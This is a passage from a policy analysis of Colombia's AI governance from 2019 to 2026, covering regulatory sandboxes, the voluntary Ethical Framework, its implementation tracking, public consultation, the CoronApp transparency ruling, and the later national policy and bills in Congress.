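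Sandboxes also expose customers to risk. They often protect a company from action by the regulator but not from claims by third parties, and companies do not usually obtain informed consent from the people on whom they test a product. Spain's AI sandbox decree makes participants liable for damage to third parties. But according to Camacho Gutiérrez, the OECD suggested in a 2023 publication not applying the usual liability rules, to avoid discouraging companies from joining.

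### What Colombia tried

CONPES gave the presidency two sandbox tasks in the 2019 policy. The presidency was to coordinate test environments in four sectors, including finance, by December 2021, and by December 2022 to plan technical help for supervisors that wanted AI sandboxes or "regulatory beaches". Muñoz's office and CAF produced a conceptual model for both sandboxes and beaches.

The model, which the presidency apparently put out for consultation in August 2020, drew on sandboxes in the United Kingdom, Singapore and Australia. A beach admits more companies and sectors than a sandbox, lasts more than a year, and is meant to solve problems across an industry as well as give feedback on particular innovations. A sandbox might test one lender's scoring model, while a beach might bring together banks, insurers and phone companies to work out how any of them should explain an automated refusal.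 When Muñoz and colleagues wrote about beaches in May 2021, Colombia had not yet set one up.

Their main Colombian example is a financial sandbox. Decree 1234 of 14 September 2020, the subject of *Sandbox regulatorio para la Industria Fintech*, created a controlled space where companies could test innovative financial products for up to two years. The first pilot let financial institutions test "cash-in" and "cash-out" (deposits to and withdrawals from cryptocurrency exchanges). A financial institution handled the transfers so that the authorities could trace them.

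This sandbox is reasonable, but it has little to do with AI. The San Andrés paper presents it as an application of the conceptual model for AI, although the government issued the decree less than four weeks after the apparent date of the consultation text. The other paper states that such sandboxes improve the understanding of AI. A supervisor may learn about money laundering or volatility by watching pesos move in and out of a crypto exchange, but it is hard to see what they would learn about machine learning. The authors describe what the government could learn from the pilot but report no results.

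The model had a clearer effect on Decree 1732 of 2021, which regulates "special environments" for supervision and control. In the preamble, the government states that it based the proposal on the model from Muñoz's office and CAF. The decree also creates a commission to promote other experimental forms of regulation. Although the model was about AI, it helped produce a general legal basis for sandboxes, which is a more lasting achievement than the crypto pilot.

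Colombia's Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), which enforces data protection law, launched the country's one sandbox specifically for AI. It concerned privacy by design and by default, which means building data protection into a product from the start and making the protective settings standard. The first draft, SIC's *Sandbox sobre privacidad desde el diseño y por defecto* (2020), came out that November and cites the presidency's conceptual model. According to SIC's *Sandbox on privacy by design and by default in AI projects* (2021), citizens, companies, associations and authorities made 17 submissions and 77 comments, which the agency answered in February 2021.

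SIC had a narrow legal basis for its sandbox. In the final Spanish text, *Sandbox sobre privacidad desde el diseño y por defecto* (2021), SIC acknowledged that Colombia's 2012 data protection law does not include privacy by design. It relied instead on its power to recommend changes to the rules as technology develops. That power does not allow it to suspend the law, so companies presumably got more advice on compliance than relief from it.

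Camacho Gutiérrez lists the sandbox as deployed in 2021 and says it had completed its second phase. No other Latin American country in her comparison had got that far. But the results are unclear, including which products changed and whether SIC recommended amending the law, the obvious test given the power it had invoked. In February 2024, the science ministry still stressed the importance of setting up regulatory sandboxes in its AI roadmap. Even if SIC's trial had produced strong evidence for or against new rules, the question remained unsettled.

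The San Andrés paper recommends that Colombia consider a sandbox like that of Norway's data protection authority, which offers free guidance on AI and personal data. It doesn't mention SIC's sandbox, which is odd because the three people who wrote it had already praised that project in *Global Policy* for doing something very similar.

### Prototypes and international standards

Policy prototyping tests a rule before it becomes law, unlike a sandbox, which tests a product. Companies choose an AI application and act as if a draft law already covered it, which shows where the wording is unclear and what compliance would cost. The main example in both papers is Open Loop, a programme started by Facebook that tested a risk assessment procedure with companies in Europe. Participants concluded that lawmakers should set out how to assess risk, with clear guidance and written reasons for each decision,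 rather than simply prescribe which applications are high-risk.

Muñoz and colleagues wanted companies to test the Ethical Framework in this way so that the government could draft a version for the private sector. The proposal is useful, and testing is cheaper than discovering the same problems after a law is in force. But companies are better at measuring their own costs than harm to others, and a technology company's programme is likely to favour flexible procedures. Muñoz and colleagues recognise part of this problem, since they want civil society to comment on the likely harms of a draft policy.

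The paper treats the OECD AI Principles as a starting point that still has to be put into practice. It proposes a technical standard based on those principles and the Ethical Framework. The standard would require a step-by-step risk assessment, focus on a system's effects and include certification by an independent third party. Outside certification would go well beyond the algorithm register, which relies on self-reporting.

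Muñoz and colleagues also wanted Colombia to help develop a standard for all of Latin America. They argue that the region's countries share high inequality and weak digital education, both of which make AI's risks worse. A common standard would also address their worry about companies leaving, although they do not draw the connection. A large company can easily leave one small market but would lose much more by leaving a whole region.

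The San Andrés paper goes further in its conclusion. It endorses UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, then still in preparation, and states that Colombia "should take sturdier action when regulating AI" where ethical risks are concerned. This is a striking position for the head of the president's office to sign. Muñoz and his co-authors do not specify what action they mean, and their specific recommendations are for sandboxes, prototypes, courses and consultation. But in *Global Policy* they discuss rules for particular sectors favourably, citing a proposed New York City law that would require yearly bias audits of hiring software, so they were at least open to binding rules in some areas.

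Muñoz's later public statements are much less informative. HiCue Speakers, an agency that offers him for talks, lists his book *IA más allá de los algoritmos* (2024) and a talk on regulation in which he proposes a balance between innovation, regulation and economic development. That description does not mention binding law, and almost anyone in this debate could accept it. His fellowship at the European Council on Foreign Relations does not show his position on binding law either. There is no clear sign that he has changed his mind since 2021, but there is little evidence to go on.

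### Rights without a remedy

Colombian legal scholars object that a principle nobody can enforce gives an injured person no remedy. Ulrich Astaiza considers it unacceptable to leave a grey area in which companies can use Colombia as a testing ground for harmful projects. He wants SIC to run a compulsory register that classifies AI programs by risk and keeps out those with unacceptable risk, with penalties for organisations that fail to register. Vargas-Chaves (2025), in *Hacia una regulación ética y sostenible de la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, also sees a critical need to move from soft law to enforceable standards.

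The objection is somewhat too broad, and Ulrich Astaiza partly narrows it himself. He thinks Colombia's procedures for claiming damages are fairly complete and need no major reform. The constitution makes the state liable for unlawful damage it causes, and the civil code requires anyone who harms another person through fault to pay compensation. So a woman who loses a subsidy because of a faulty algorithm can already go to court.

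To prove her case, she needs to know how the system reached its result, but its owner can refuse to reveal the code on grounds of intellectual property. The framework's voluntary principle of explanation does not help her. Ulrich Astaiza proposes that courts order disclosure under strict confidentiality, possibly with a deposit from the claimant to cover any loss to the owner. This seems more practical than sanctions for breaches of an ethics code, because it gives her the evidence she needs.

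Muñoz could reply that a voluntary guide on AI leaves the constitution, data protection law and civil liability fully in force. *Regulación adaptativa de la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (Correcha Ángel and Morales Rueda, 2026) provides a good example. In 2024 the Constitutional Court needed no special AI statute to review a judge's use of ChatGPT in a ruling on a disabled child's medical costs. It found no breach of due process, because the judge had consulted the chatbot only after reaching a decision. Muñoz could add that a law written in 2019 would have been designed for simpler systems and might already need replacing.

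This is a decent reply for cases that come to light. The judge had copied the chatbot's answers into the ruling, so their use was public. Somebody whose score falls in a government database may never learn that an algorithm was involved, which makes general rights hard to use. The argument about timing has also weakened. Waiting for evidence was reasonable in 2019, but the sandboxes meant to supply it have produced little that the public can see.

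Binding law also has practical problems. Vargas-Chaves supports the bill the science ministry proposed in 2025, but he thinks its success depends on funding, clear definitions and the capacity of the institutions in charge. A right to complain does little to help people if the supervisor has no specialists to investigate. He also worries about the bill's effect on small and medium-sized businesses.

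Correcha Ángel and Morales Rueda propose combining the two approaches. A framework law would set out principles, rights, duties and limits, while regulatory sandboxes would help authorities work out the details. Congress would review the law regularly and use evidence of AI's effects to tighten or loosen it. A national system of independent audits would examine algorithms and their use, and organisations would have to report serious incidents. If a system affected someone's legal position, for example by deciding on a subsidy, they would have a right to an explanation and to human review through a special administrative procedure.

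This is the best of the proposals, because it puts the right to challenge a decision into law while leaving technical details open to revision. Muñoz could accept much of it without contradicting his 2021 papers, in which he already favours experiments, independent certification and some rules for particular sectors. He would have to give up the idea that the absence of sanctions is an advantage in itself. The audits would be the expensive part, because Colombia would need to pay enough specialists who are independent of both the agencies and their suppliers.

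## What was carried out and what followed after 2022

The 2019 policy relied on several new bodies to give the government expertise it lacked. The presidency was responsible for most of them, so they are the part of the plan most closely connected to Muñoz.

### The centre, the council and the task force

The Medellín centre, an affiliate of the World Economic Forum, already had a strategic committee when CONPES approved the policy. The presidency had from January 2020 to May 2021 to carry out a work plan that would make the centre help shape public policy. CONPES wanted the centre to lead in gathering evidence for AI policies and standards, partly by creating metrics for the effects of AI systems in Colombia. This was one of the better ideas in the plan, since most of the other actions produced guidance and this one could have shown whether guidance worked.

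CONPES also wanted a council of international experts inside the centre to advise the government and keep it informed about new standards and technology. The presidency had until October 2020 to arrange the necessary legal change. The centre's strategic committee would then elect the members from a list of experienced candidates.

Colciencias had until August 2020 to set up a way of bringing AI experts to Colombia, which included mapping foreign universities that might become partners. This action was separate from the council, which would only have given advice.

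The AI task force was not among the policy's twenty AI actions. Guío wrote the document on the task force in November 2020 for CAF and Muñoz's office.

In a report for Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights group, Camacho Gutiérrez (2022) listed seven AI documents from the government and checked how far it had got with them.

| Document | Body in charge | Status in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical Framework | Presidency | Published |
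| AI task force | Presidency | Published |
| Model for sandboxes and beaches | Presidency | Draft |
| International AI council | Presidency | Draft |
| Governance model for data infrastructure | Presidency | Draft |
| Digital transformation framework | MinTIC | Published |
| Privacy sandbox | SIC and the presidential adviser's office | Published |

All three drafts belonged to the presidency. The council's deadline passed while Muñoz was still the adviser on digital transformation, and its founding document was still a draft after he had been promoted to run the president's office. The publication of a document on a task force also does not show that the task force ever met.

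Camacho Gutiérrez notes that Colombia received praise in international rankings for, among other things, creating groups of international experts. If that praise referred to this council, Colombia received credit for something that existed only as a draft.

### A completion rate of 98.75%

CONPES set up a tracking system for the whole policy. Each agency reported on its own actions, using indicators in a spreadsheet attached to the policy, and DNP combined the reports. The seven cut-off dates fell every six months from 31 December 2019 to 31 December 2022, and a closing report was due on 30 June 2023.

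According to UNESCO's *Colombia* (2025), an assessment of the country's readiness to use AI ethically, DNP's tracking system showed the 2019 policy as 98.75% implemented. If all 63 actions counted equally, the unfinished part would amount to less than one action.

But the figure is poor evidence of results, because the plan mostly called for documents. The labour ministry could finish its study of AI and employment without any displaced worker finding a new job. To show an effect on citizens or firms, the government would have needed other figures, such as how many agencies changed a system after reading the Ethical Framework, or how often a benefits program made mistakes before and after.

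An unfinished document can also have an effect. The model for sandboxes and beaches was still a draft in 2022, but the government had already drawn on it for Decree 1732. The Ethical Framework was finished, but when Camacho Gutiérrez asked people in the private sector whether it had affected their work, they said it had not been a matter of interest or concern. Academics told her they cited it and put it on reading lists. Her sample was only about a dozen people, but their answers are some of the only direct evidence on whether the framework changed anyone's behaviour.

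UNESCO's recommendations are another reason to be sceptical of the 98.75% implementation figure. They include setting up AI sandboxes, encouraging public purchases of AI and creating an advisory committee of experts. CONPES had ordered some version of all three in 2019, so if the policy had been almost fully implemented, UNESCO should have had less reason to recommend them again. SIC had done some of this work through its privacy sandbox, which accepted three projects in 2021 and 2022.

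### How the government consulted people

Camacho Gutiérrez mainly studied public participation. She compared the seven consultations with DNP's own 2017 guide, read the comments and the official replies, and interviewed people from universities, companies, civil society and one government body. Karisma had taken part in consultations of this kind, so she was not a neutral observer, but many of her findings are easy to check.

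None of the seven consultations appeared on the government's central consultation portal, and no agency published a full timetable. The presidency took comments on the Ethical Framework from 20 August to 7 October 2020, but its website later gave a closing date of June 2021 with no record of the change. Three versions of the text appeared on three different websites. Muñoz publicised the consultations on the framework and the sandbox model from his personal Twitter account. This shows his interest, but people who did not follow him could easily have missed the consultations.

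Agencies published replies to comments in only four of the seven cases. The presidency answered comments on the framework and the sandbox model in a single spreadsheet, where officials thanked people, defended the draft, and accepted or rejected suggestions. One interviewee said that "un excel no es diálogo" (a spreadsheet is not dialogue). SIC did better with its privacy sandbox, publishing opening and closing dates, grouping the comments by topic and committing to specific improvements.

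Muñoz and colleagues wrote that the conclusions of every discussion table went into the final framework. Camacho Gutiérrez found at least 273 written comments on the first draft but no analysis of which ones had changed the text. Of the six technical tables, only the one organised by the Berkman Klein Center reported its attendance, which was more than 25 experts. One of her interviewees attended it by closed invitation. Outsiders have no way to confirm Muñoz's account, though this does not prove that the government ignored people.

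She also criticised the evidence behind the documents. The first draft of the framework had a section justifying it, which mentioned courts and policing but no particular system in use in Colombia. Later versions omitted the section. This is a serious weakness in a guide to existing risks, and odd for a government whose policy required evidence before any regulation of AI. As a voluntary guide, the framework was technically exempt from that rule, but it could have followed the same standard.

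### What the 2019 policy left undone

CONPES published the *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), or CONPES 4144, under the next president, Gustavo Petro. The council accepted that Colombia had made progress since 2019 in building the conditions for adopting digital technology, but it found that the country was still poorly equipped to adopt AI or use it ethically.

The diagnosis lists weak governance, low investment in research, a shortage of skilled people and low use of AI in public bodies and companies. Most of these problems were already in the 2019 diagnosis, and no government could have solved them in three years. The more telling finding is that Colombia had too little capacity to verify, evaluate and apply the ethical principles of AI, which is what the Ethical Framework's tools were supposed to do.

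UNESCO's assessment broadly supports the criticism made by the new government, which has reasons to find fault with its predecessor's work. UNESCO's method covers five areas: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technology and infrastructure. Three consultants wrote the report with information and comments from the presidency and several ministries, so it is partly a joint product with the government and its criticism is probably rather mild.

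Even so, the consultants concluded that poor coordination had left Colombia with fragmented AI policy and regulation, and noted that the country had no AI authority. They also had no specific information about AI's impact on the economy, the sort of evidence that CONPES had wanted the Medellín centre to collect. Their recommendations, made six years after the first national policy, include evaluating how agencies implement AI policy and creating performance indicators for the ethical adoption of AI.

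### The CoronApp ruling

During the Duque years, a citizen asked for the source code of CoronApp, the government's COVID-19 app, and the authorities refused. On 26 February 2025, the Constitutional Court ordered them to disclose it.

In *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025), the Corte Constitucional held that the refusal violated the right of access to public information. A 2014 transparency law requires a public body that wants to keep information secret to prove that releasing it would cause harm, and the authorities had not done so. According to the law firm OlarteMoure's *Algorithmic transparency*, the court decided that publishing the code would not endanger security or users' personal data. The court also criticised the lower courts for accepting, without properly weighing the interests involved, that technical complexity or legal doubt could justify secrecy.

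The case concerns events during Muñoz's time in government. He was the president's digital adviser when the pandemic began and later oversaw the vaccination plan, but that does not make him responsible for the refusal. The ruling is better read as a judgment on how the government of the time treated transparency a few months before and after it was writing that principle into the Ethical Framework.

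The case also tests the argument that general law can protect people without a special AI statute. General law was enough here, as the court relied on the constitution and an ordinary transparency law. But the decision came about five years after the pandemic began, when very few people still had a practical reason to inspect the app. Enforcement this slow offers little protection when software changes every few months.

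The ruling's wider effect may matter more. Its fourth order led to *Estándares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado* (2025), a joint directive from the inspector general (Procuraduría General de la Nación) and the ombudsman (Defensoría del Pueblo). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, public bodies must publish information about the algorithmic systems they use, and their contractors must follow the same instructions. A body asked about source code must provide either the code or an explanation of it. This is weaker than what the CoronApp claimant won, because an agency that would rather not be examined will presumably choose the explanation.

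Muñoz's algorithm register had a similar purpose but relied on agencies' concern for their reputation. The directive keeps public disclosure and makes it mandatory.

### New policies under Petro

Several bodies in Petro's government produced a lot of AI policy at the same time, which helps explain UNESCO's complaint about fragmentation. In 2023 MinTIC launched Colombia PotencIA Digital, a programme for connectivity, digital education and innovation, with a target of training a million people in digital skills. One of its projects aimed to introduce AI models in 50 local governments. In February 2024 the science ministry issued its AI roadmap, and DNP presented a national digital strategy that also covered AI.

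The science ministry's roadmap covers adoption, ethics and sustainability. It contains 130 "innovation routes" in five groups, from education to cybersecurity and defence, and with so many it is hard to tell what the ministry considered most important. The ministry held regional discussions with 3,173 people. It also planned a committee of AI experts to advise the government, much as CONPES had planned an international council in 2019.

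CONPES 4144, approved on 14 February 2025, was an attempt to pull this together. It has 106 actions up to 2030, under six objectives:

1. Strengthen governance and apply ethical principles.
2. Improve data and technological infrastructure.
3. Support research, development and innovation.
4. Develop skills and digital talent.
5. Identify, prevent and reduce risks.
6. Increase the use of AI in public bodies, companies and regions.

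The estimated cost is 479,273 million pesos, or about US$117 million. This is nearly four times the 2019 figure before adjusting for inflation, but it covers about twice as many years. Like the 2019 budget, it covers more than AI, since the second objective includes internet connections across the country.

The fifth objective is the clearest change from Muñoz's period. In 2019 CONPES treated risk mainly as a matter for principles, guides and studies. The new policy has separate lines of action on job losses, privacy, intellectual property, inequality and the environment, and physical and mental harm. Many of these still focus on monitoring, so they may end up producing more reports. Another line of action calls for ways to verify that public bodies and companies follow ethical principles, which would fill the gap identified in the diagnosis.

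DNP also consulted more people this time than took part in the Ethical Framework's consultation. It held working groups with 137 participants and received about a thousand comments on the draft. Camacho Gutiérrez's objection would still apply, however, if nobody can trace what the comments changed.

The Presidencia de la República's new ethics guide for national public bodies followed UNESCO's assessment. The presidency based the guide's principles on those of the OECD, the United Nations, UNESCO and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, and not on the nine principles of 2021. It described the guide's principles as minimums that each agency should build on. The first two are that AI should serve people and the public good, and that systems should be transparent, explainable and accountable.

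The guide is more concrete than the 2021 framework in places. Under the second principle, for example, an agency might keep records of each version of a model, its training, its data sources and its audits. If a benefits system started rejecting more people after an update, an auditor could use those records to find out what had changed. The presidency also suggested assessing a system's impact before putting it into use.

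The guide is voluntary, like Muñoz's framework. But its authors called it an indispensable step towards binding legislation, which Muñoz and his colleagues had left for the long term.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has passed only one law specifically on AI. Law 2502 of 2025 increases the penalty for impersonating someone if the offender uses AI to do it. A broader bill modelled on the European Union's AI Act lapsed in 2025.

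The science ministry then introduced Bill 043 of 2025, with support from MinTIC and the education ministry. It combined more than thirteen earlier proposals. As Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular* explains, it sorted AI systems by the harm they could do:

- **Prohibited:** systems that manipulate people without their knowledge, social scoring, and live facial recognition in public places. A judge could allow facial recognition in urgent cases, such as a search for a missing person.
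- **High risk:** systems for hiring, state subsidies, predicting reoffending, and police or criminal investigations. These would be legal under strict supervision.
- **Everything else:** chatbots, translators and film recommendations, for example. The main duty would be to tell people that they were dealing with AI.

The bill also provided for a supervisory authority led by the science ministry, an unpaid council of experts and test zones for new systems. The council and test zones resembled parts of Muñoz's work in government, but the bans, the authority and the chapter on civil and criminal liability went far beyond anything he had adopted there.

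Petro gave the bill urgent status in September 2025, and a joint group from both chambers met at least three times. In December a senator from his party said there was agreement on it. But Congress never voted on the bill, and it lapsed on 19 June 2026 because Colombian law requires Congress to shelve bills that are not passed within two legislative years.

The bill might not have dealt with the newest problems. In September 2026 the journalist Camilo Andrés García reported on a Facebook page with 1,146 AI-generated videos and 384.5 million views. Fifty of the videos mentioned the new president, Abelardo de la Espriella, and all fifty supported him, using reporters and witnesses who do not exist. García did not identify who ran the page or link it to the government. Facebook had labelled the videos as AI content, but some viewers still thought they showed real events. A similar label might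 have satisfied the bill, unless the authority treated the videos as covert manipulation.

### Since August 2026

De la Espriella took office in August 2026. In his inaugural speech he promised to bring Colombia into the fourth industrial revolution and to prioritise education in AI, programming, data science and robotics. In *Colombia tiene documentos sobre IA, lo que no tiene es una política* (2026), a column for the news magazine Semana, Harold Castilla Devoz agreed with the direction but pointed out that the speech contained no figures, targets or budget. Its vocabulary is close to that of the Duque government, which also put the fourth industrial revolution at the centre of its digital policy. One speech is not enough to tell whether Duque's preference for voluntary rules will also return.

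Regulation is on the new government's agenda, according to Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026), but the debate rests with Congress. Within about a month of the old bill's end, Congress had at least three new general proposals. In October, Lozano was still asking in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* (2026) what the country would lose by not having a law.

One of the new proposals, Bill 025 of 2026, comes from the Historic Pact, Petro's party. It covers developers, providers and users of AI systems. Those responsible for systems that could significantly affect people's rights would have to assess risks, be transparent, keep humans in control and monitor the results, or face sanctions. Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, accepts that Colombia needs rules but argues that the bill copies Europe's structure without the institutions,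 experts or enforcement capacity to make it work.

Budget figures support his objection. Castilla Devoz reports that the budget of the science ministry, which would have led the AI authority under the previous bill, fell from about 267,000 million pesos in 2025 to just over 120,000 million in the draft budget for 2026. But weak institutions are a problem for voluntary rules too, since an agency without specialists can hardly carry out a proper risk assessment, even if a guide recommends one. Congress could first apply the duties to the state's own high-risk systems, where the 2025 directive already requires disclosure, and extend them to companies once a supervisor has the staff to check compliance.

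CONPES 4144 was written to outlast Petro's term, but by late August 2026, eighteen months after its approval, there was no public progress report on it, according to the column in Semana.
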